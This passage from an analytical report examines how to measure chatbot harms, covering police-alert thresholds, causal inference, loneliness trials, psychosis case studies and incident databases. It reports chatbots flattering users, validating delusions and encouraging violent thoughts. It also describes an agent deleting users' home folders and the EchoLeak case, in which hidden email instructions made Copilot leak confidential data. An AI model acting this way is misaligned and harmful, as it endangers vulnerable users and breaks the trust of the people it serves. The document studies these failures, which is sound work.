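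More staff would not remove all the uncertainty. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies, not the users' condition, but deciding from a transcript alone whether a stranger is in danger is probably no easier.

### The privacy cost of looking

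All of this searching involves conversations that people believed were private. OpenAI called them "among the most sensitive information in your digital life" while resisting a demand for 20 million private conversations from The New York Times, which is suing the company. The newspaper, which had earlier asked for 1.4 billion, hoped to find users getting around its paywall, which is unrelated to safety. A company that keeps conversations to investigate harm also creates a store of private information that others may want.

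Staff and contractors can also read conversations for reasons unrelated to danger. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked internal documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Removing names gives only partial protection, since researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

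A company can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by separating the measurement of harm from intervention, since much of the measurement needs less access to personal information. To estimate how common a harm is, the company can run classifiers over conversations, keep only the totals and have people read a small sample without account details. It has to know which account a conversation came from if it wants to help that particular user.

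Restraint in reporting users may also be safer. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some of those in the most trouble may stop confiding in it, move to a model that nobody monitors, or hide what they mean. The company would then have fewer alarming conversations to detect, even though the danger would be no lower. How many people would react this way is unknown, and the proportion probably differs between people considering suicide and people planning an attack.

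### When to alert the police

Mother Jones (2026) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user after the company's automated system flagged the user's extensive activity describing gun violence. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

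The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother, then five pupils and a teacher at a local school. She injured 27 other people before killing herself, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*.

The software and human reviewers found one alarming account among hundreds of millions, but the process failed at the decision that followed. The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened another account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, refers to "various accounts". If a company bans a dangerous person but can't detect their return, it can end up knowing less about them than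 before.

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, then wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police some months earlier. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour now helped assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

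In April, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

One way to think about the threshold is to compare the harm on each side. Let p be the chance that a user really plans an attack, B the harm that an alert would prevent on average if so, and C the harm done by a needless alert. An alert does more good than harm when

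p > C / (B + C)

If B is 99 times C, the company should alert the police whenever p is above 1%. But B depends on what the police can do with the information. If they could stop only a tenth as many attacks as the company assumed, the threshold would rise to about 9%. Both thresholds are far below the probability at which most people would call a possible mass shooting "credible and imminent".

Careful review makes such a threshold more practical. In the earlier example, the best classifier flagged about 81,000 people for planning violence, fewer than 1% of them correctly. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the real planners and clear 98% of the others. They would refer about 2,200 people a week to the police, of whom roughly 26% had a real plan. That easily passes both thresholds, but the other 1,600 or so people intended no violence. The harm from a needless visit may also be much greater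 for someone in a mental health crisis, or in a country where the police are dangerous.

The formula leaves out the effect on everybody else, including users who stop confiding in the chatbot. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours greater openness from AI companies over more reports to the police. Openness would help to settle the dispute, because outsiders cannot judge a threshold without knowing how many users it flags and how often the alerts are right. Openness alone would not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but a company could also refer more cases to the police and publish how many it referred and how many turned out to be serious.

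OpenAI's previously flagged cases could supply some of those numbers. Counting the ones that qualify for police referral under its new criteria would directly measure how many the old threshold excluded. Solomon said in March that the company would review these cases and refer them to the police where appropriate. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when asked, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The Logic reported that Altman had told Solomon the reassessments were already under way, and that Solomon had also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

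### When to alert the family

For a teenager in distress, a parent is often better to contact than a police officer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced parental controls, including alerts to parents when the system detects that their child is in acute distress. A false alarm will usually lead to an awkward conversation at home, so the company can send these alerts on weaker evidence than it would need to contact the police.

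The alerts reach only families who have linked their accounts, and a teenager who wants to avoid them can open another account. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and an alert could reveal a secret, such as their sexuality, that they have good reason to keep. A reviewer who reads the conversation before the alert goes out might notice these risks, which is another reason the number of reviewers matters. The alert can also tell the parent that the child may need help without quoting what the child wrote.

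Adults are harder to help in this way because the company generally does not know whom to call. It could ask users to name a trusted person in advance, but users who have withdrawn from friends and family and talk mainly to the chatbot may be the least likely to name anyone.

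## Judging whether the model caused the harm

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis without the chatbot. Some may have got worse because of it, and others may be alive because it persuaded them to seek help. To tell these groups apart, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot, which they can't do from a count of conversations or incidents.

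### Crises that would have happened anyway

A yearly US government survey of more than 60,000 people asks about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, reported these results for 2025:

| In the past year | Adults | Ages 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Had serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% (13.9 million) | 10.3% (2.6 million) |
| Made a suicide plan | 1.8% (4.9 million) | 5.1% (1.3 million) |
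| Attempted suicide | 0.9% (2.3 million) | 2.9% (738,000) |

The share of adults who made a plan is 12 times OpenAI's 0.15%, which might suggest that ChatGPT's users are unusually safe. But the survey counts everyone who made a plan at any time in the year, while OpenAI counts people who show signs in a particular week. If each person who makes a plan shows signs of it in w weeks of the year, then

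weekly share = yearly share × w / 52

If 1.8% of people plan suicide in a given year, the share who show signs of it to the chatbot in a given week depends on w, the average number of weeks a year in which each of them does so. The weekly share is 0.035% if w is 1 and 0.42% if w is 12, and it matches OpenAI's 0.15% if w is about 4.3. If half of these people never mention their plans to the chatbot, the other half would have to show signs in an average of almost nine weeks each to produce the same 0.15%. Nobody has published the value of w. The survey also covers only the United States and relies on what people remember and admit, while OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide and relies on software that scans their messages. The two figures therefore can't show whether suicidal planning is more or less common among ChatGPT users than among other people.

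Base rates help estimate how many tragedies will involve a chatbot by coincidence. Suppose a product has a billion users, and 10 in 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. That is 100,000 deaths a year, or about 1,900 a week, and many of these people would have recent chatbot conversations in their accounts. If the chatbot raised everyone's risk by 1%, it would cause another 1,000 deaths a year, but these would be very hard to distinguish from the other 100,000.

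National trends don't settle whether chatbots caused harm either, because too much else changed over the same period. Suicide plans and attempts rose among US adults between 2021 and 2025 but fell among adolescents, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *US illicit drug use rose by 7.8 million people since 2021*. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so looking at only one age group could make chatbots seem either harmful or protective.

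### Causation in one case and in a population

In a single case, the usual test is whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the chatbot. A stricter test of the product is whether the harm would have happened if the chatbot had replied safely. The answers can differ, because a user might have developed a delusion without any chatbot but might have gone to hospital weeks earlier if the chatbot had urged them to. A chatbot can also be one of several causes, along with drugs, lost sleep or an existing illness.

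For a population, the test is whether harm is more common among people who use the product than it would be if the same people did not. If using it multiplies the risk by R, then

share of users' cases caused by the product = (R − 1) / R

If R is 1.5, a third of the cases would not have happened without the product, and if R is 2, half would not have. So when R is above 2 and nothing else is known about a case, the product more likely than not caused it.

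The formula assumes that the product never prevents harm. Suppose that without a chatbot, 100 users would have had a crisis. The chatbot prevents 40 of those crises but causes 40 others. The total is still 100, so R is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the chatbot caused 40% of the crises that occurred.

The most reliable way to measure R is a randomised trial, because chance decides who uses the product and the groups differ only by luck at the start. But suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size. At 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. To detect an increase of 1%, they would need about 1.6 billion in each.

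Companies can run much larger comparisons, because they already give new versions to random groups of users. If each of two groups had 8 million people, and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a week, a company would usually detect a relative difference of about 4% in that rate between versions. It would still have to work out what the difference meant, because a warmer model might lead more people to confide in it without making anyone more suicidal.

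### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Smaller trials have measured milder and more common effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

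On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers accounted for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone whose month is going badly may chat more, so this finding doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness.

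The comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence, but the differences were small. In the researchers' model, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale than people who typed. The model adjusted for time spent chatting. The voice groups chatted for longer, partly because of the voice itself, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias the comparison.

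A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare harms. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of appearing even once among 981 people.

A newer experiment included the missing comparison by having people stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

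Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the other group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some described asking family or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group's emotional state and general well-being did not change measurably.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of a chatbot affects people's social lives, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the others did, but among participants who shared their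 usage records, ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups. The 14-day group's other answers may also partly reflect what they thought the experiment was for.

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is tiny for one person. But if it applied equally to everyone and loneliness followed a bell curve, the share of people who are extremely lonely (at least two standard deviations above the old average) would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about six million more people per billion.

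Other experiments found that chatbots relieve loneliness, and their results may differ because they used different comparisons. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study it describes, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person, though participants had briefly met that person beforehand. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish, loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among those given the app. A chatbot may comfort someone for an evening but also replace, over months, the small requests for help that keep people in touch.

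### What conversations can show

Transcripts cover far more people than trials do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

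| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

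"Potential" here refers to what happened in the chat, such as Claude confirming a user's belief in a government plot, whether or not the user came to believe anything new. The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion in both moderate and severe cases, so these figures do not mean that 48 of every 76 severe cases led to harm.

Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the figures could also overestimate the harm Claude caused. Someone who already believed in a plot before opening the chat, and then acted on that belief, could show the same signs. In the most common pattern, users actively sought confirmation and built on it. Nobody can tell how much difference the confirmation made without knowing what they would have done otherwise.

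In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that no harm occurred, as OpenAI had learned from its GPT-4o update.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

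These logs are good evidence that the chatbots behaved badly, but weaker evidence that this behaviour caused the delusions, because the study has no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them almost as often. Messages about romance and sentience were more common in long conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether these messages kept people talking or appeared because people talked for so long.

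### Delusions in medical records

Doctors' notes come from outside the chat and can include a patient's earlier history. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis.

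Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI in unrelated ways. People may be most vulnerable early in the illness. But 24 of the 28 had already received outpatient treatment, and the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18, it had amplified existing symptoms.

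Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is hardly comparable to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the researchers say their figure "converges" with it. Their figure covers psychiatric patients over more than three years and counts only cases that doctors' notes connected to a chatbot, while OpenAI's covers all users in one week and counts signs of illness from any cause. The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though they don't claim that it was the cause. ChatGPT's audience grew more than sixfold between January 2024 and February 2026, which could produce the same pattern.

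A Danish study of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients found 38 whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. It also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms. Aarhus University's *New research* says the study does not document a direct causal link and that many cases have probably gone undetected. The records mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or a doctor asked.

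The OECD's incident monitor left out that caution when it listed the study. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classified the study on the grounds that chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Anyone who counts such entries as confirmed harm will be treating a possible connection as proven.

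Reports from affected people and their families contain more detail but are less representative. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Clinicians identified delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot reportedly validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide.

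Only 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the true share is probably higher. The figure was 55% when people described their own case and 9% when someone else did, perhaps because family members didn't know about the diagnosis or didn't think to mention it. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as an early warning signal, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reaches a similar conclusion about the evidence on "AI-associated psychosis" and notes that the term is not an established diagnosis.

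### Reading one person's history

A single case sometimes gives better evidence of cause than a large survey because investigators can check what came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI only after his diagnosis, while medication was having limited effect. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have started his illness, but it may have made treatment harder.

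*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose psychosis was attributed to drugs. But the chat excerpts appear to show the chatbot reinforcing the patient's delusions and contradicting medical advice, so it could have prolonged an episode that drugs started.

Timing alone can be misleading evidence that a chatbot caused harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 cases from news reports, in which the harm followed chatbot use lasting from less than 48 hours to months. Risk also tends to build up gradually, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, so the most alarming message in a log may come long after the damage began. More convincing evidence would be a belief that first appears in the chatbot's words, grows as the chatbot confirms it, and fades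 when the person stops using the chatbot. But people often stop using a chatbot when they enter hospital, where they also get medication and sleep, so these may be why the belief fades.

Chat logs are central to the lawsuits over suicides and delusions because they preserve the exact words and their order. But each side has reason to quote selectively. A family's lawyers will look for replies that encouraged the suicide or delusion, and a company's lawyers will look for replies that recommended a helpline. A log of thousands of messages may contain both, so a fair judgement requires the whole log. It also requires evidence that the log doesn't record, such as what the person drank, how they slept and what they told their friends.

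### Harm that a chatbot prevents

Prevented harm leaves even less evidence, because incident databases don't record cases like that of a person who talks to a chatbot on a bad night and calls a friend in the morning.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Benefits were widespread, but those who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more reliance on AI and more chatbot behaviour that made harm easier. The average user may therefore benefit while those in the greatest danger fare worse. The survey could not include anyone who had died, and people who had tried a chatbot once and disliked it were probably less likely to take part.

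The benefit also depends on what people would do without a chatbot. In SAMHSA's survey, about half of American adults with a mental illness had received treatment in the past year, so many of the others may have no other help. Yet most participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. A chatbot might replace a conversation they would have had with a friend, or it might be the only place where they mention the problem.

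Suppose that in one week a chatbot talks to 1.2 million people who are planning suicide, makes matters worse for one in 1,000 and helps five in 1,000. It would harm 1,200 people and help 6,000. Withdrawing it would do more harm than good, but this doesn't excuse the 1,200 cases if a safer version could have avoided them and still helped the 6,000. Net benefit is the right measure for deciding whether a chatbot should exist, but to judge whether the company made it safe enough, it is better to compare it with the safest version the company could reasonably have offered.

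### Tracing an agent's mistake

When an AI agent deletes files or sends money to the wrong account, the link between its action and the damage is usually clear, but it is harder to establish why the agent acted that way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident through a chain of causes. It divides the causes into *system factors*, *contextual factors* and *cognitive errors*. "Cognitive" describes the step at which the agent's behaviour went wrong and does not imply that it thinks like a person.

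Their method can be applied to the files that users lost to GPT-5.6, using what OpenAI disclosed:

| Type of cause | What it includes | GPT-5.6 file deletions |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the system prompt, and the software that connects the model to its tools | A model more prone than its predecessor to actions users would object to |
| Contextual factors | The task, the available tools and the information the agent receives | Full access to the computer, often with the sandbox and automatic review switched off |
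| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Deleting the real home folder instead of a temporary one |

Each row calls for a different fix. OpenAI could retrain the model, restrict its access or block the dangerous command, and it did some of each. Investigators who concluded only that the agent had deleted the wrong folder would have missed two of these fixes.

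To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators need three kinds of records:

- activity logs, including the prompts, the material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each
- documentation of the system, including the exact version and a list of recent changes
- details of the tools, including their permissions, errors and state before and after the incident

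Public information is often not enough to judge whether the model caused the harm. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or had recognized that it wasn't one and obeyed it anyway. Copilot's written reasoning might help answer this, though such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

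With complete records, investigators can rerun an incident involving an agent, which is impossible after a suicide or a psychosis. They can give the same version of the agent the same task hundreds of times, repeat the runs with the sandbox switched on or one sentence removed from the prompt, and compare how often it fails. This is close to a randomised trial of a single incident. They need access to the old model, a copy of the original files and enough runs to allow for the randomness in the agent's choices.

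Judging whether the model caused the harm also requires that the logs still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. A wrong figure that an agent enters in a company's accounts may not be found until the annual audit, by which time logs kept for only 30 days could be gone.

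## Telling a more dangerous model from a more widely used one

Investigators can sometimes show that a model caused one particular harm. To judge whether a product is becoming more dangerous, they have to compare many cases over time, and the number of recorded cases can rise even if the product gets safer. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both point out that a raw count combines exposure, the incident rate and people's readiness to notice and report incidents:

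recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents recorded

Suppose a database has 10 entries about a chatbot in one year and 40 in the next. Any of these changes could explain the rise:

| | Conversations | Incidents per million | Share recorded | Actual incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| More use | 400 million | 10 | 1% | 4,000 | 40 |
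| More dangerous model | 100 million | 40 | 1% | 4,000 | 40 |
| More reporting | 100 million | 10 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Safer model, with more use and more reporting | 400 million | 5 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |

The share of incidents that people report can be very small. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If that share rose to 10%, complaints would roughly double even if fraud did not increase.

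Reporting habits also change over time. Trout and colleagues note that people report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, so incidents can seem to grow with use even if they don't. As AI becomes routine, journalists may cover fewer individual failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that this second effect is much stronger. That complicates their finding that incidents have fallen relative to use, because growing underreporting would produce the same result.

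### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit an article about an incident when they happen to read one, and human editors decide whether it qualifies.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. It gets its data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

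When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and the database held 1,460. Duplicates explain some of this gap. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a report on a lawsuit months after a death can be recorded as a new incident. It also picks up articles about a type of harm in general rather than a particular event.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits their definition. Differences in pass rates compound across the stages. If 90% of one kind of case pass each stage, 53% reach the database, compared with fewer than 5% of a kind that passes each stage 60% of the time.

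This helps explain the databases' bias towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. If an American chatbot gives a shocking reply that spreads on social media, the incident will probably pass every stage. But a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in the databases, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist hears of it.

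*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar bias in 1,331 incidents involving children. Every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely lead to a distinct event that someone can report.

The databases also contain more cases about large companies in English-speaking countries than about others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This may be because OpenAI's products are more dangerous, but they also have more users and get more press coverage.

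One way to correct for press attention is to compare incidents with other news about AI. The OECD's presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. This suggests that much of the increase comes from greater coverage of AI. The stable share can't show whether AI is becoming safer, because coverage of product launches and share prices doesn't measure how much people use AI.

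The same problem affects comparisons between types of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, another OECD analysis, sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the harm grows if reporters become more interested in other themes.

Statements based on these collections can still be very influential. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed the claim that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale" to a "study".

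### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that separates changes in harm from changes in use. It starts with a precisely worded *monitoring question*, which has four parts. For their main example, these are:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them
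- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 and 2025

The exact wording keeps an analyst from comparing, say, deaths among teenagers in one year with bad replies to adults in the next.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the best evidence available. The method ranks evidence in four tiers:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports
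2. a combination of partial sources
3. a range suggested by experts
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

The result is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates. The number of real cases recorded in incident databases is only a minimum for total harm. Even that minimum is somewhat uncertain, because the AI Incident Database records allegations.

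Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and places the result in one of four *trajectories*:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: needs an urgent response | Concentrating: needs protection for the people still affected |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, so keep monitoring | Receding: may need no further action |

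Total harm can rise even on a "mitigating" trajectory. For example, if exposure triples and harm per exposure halves, total harm rises by 50%. The label can also lead readers to overestimate the effect of safeguards, because harm per exposure falls when many low-risk users join.

### Chatbots and self-harm

No company publishes how many conversations fit the monitoring question, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. They estimated that chatbots had 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

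The estimated share of poor responses is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to that model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
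| Poor responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of responses that were poor | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The trajectory is therefore "mitigating", even though the total number of poor responses rose.

To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each combination. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

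These weights are more cautious than they look because the method treats disagreement between draws as a sign of ignorance. With the same inputs, the share of poor responses falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and, since exposure rises in almost every draw, divides only the remaining 69% or so between mitigating and escalating. The 58.6% should therefore not be read as the probability that chatbots became safer.

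The draws also vary harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of poor responses. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives that share again. If 0.3% of users were actually in danger instead of 0.15%, harm and exposure would both double, but the share of poor responses would still fall from 60% to 33%. In this respect, the fall is more reliable than the weights suggest, but it depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own models.

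Mengesha and colleagues extended those results to every chatbot, even though OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other companies' products, and those products had not improved at all, there would have been about 5.1 million poor responses, or 42% of the total. That is still better than 60%, but the improvement is much smaller.

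Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users was about 51,000 people a week. At one conversation each, they would have received about 31,000 poor responses. By December 2025 there were about 365,000 such people a week, but only 8% of responses were poor, so they would have received about 29,000. That is roughly the same weekly number as in January 2024, despite a sevenfold increase in users. Most of the 4 million poor responses in 2025 came before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a rise followed by a fall from a steady change.

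A larger uncertainty is how the share of poor responses relates to the number of injuries. Injuries may be concentrated among the few people who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. If newer models improved less in those long conversations than in OpenAI's tests, injuries would have fallen by less than the share of poor responses, and they could have fallen by more if the models improved more.

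### Why the database count jumped from 2 to more than 10,000

Mengesha and colleagues made their count from the AI Incident Database by using a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many harms each one represented.

Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 for 2025 included six individual cases and three tests in which researchers got chatbots to give dangerous replies. The other three described whole groups of users or products. One of these, which reported an American Psychological Association warning about Character.AI, added little to the total. Almost all the increase came from the other two, which covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm and an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

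OpenAI's statement is better evidence of exposure than of harm. Counting its figure as harm would also penalise OpenAI for publishing it, because a company that kept its own figure secret would have a better record.

The same thing can happen with other harms. The database recorded between 13 and 1,101 victims of deepfake investment scams in 2024, and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose only from about 48,000 to 73,000.

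### A method from public health

Abraham and colleagues try to extract more from incident databases by borrowing from epidemiology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so they classified outbreaks by phase. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. no evidence that it occurs
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
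4. endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated
5. endemic but mitigated
6. rare because controls work

One study works out the phase by correcting monthly incident counts for reporting delays, dividing them by exposure where possible, and adjusting for public attention. The method was tested on driverless cars in California, where companies testing them must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

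The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports, never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the official records listed up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. They were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The official records showed five changes in the pattern of collisions, three of which did not appear in the press-based data.

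This is strong evidence against reading trends directly from the database, since journalists cover driverless cars more closely than most AI products. But the comparison may exaggerate the mismatch, because the database's cases included crashes of Teslas with a human supervising, and some cases from outside California.

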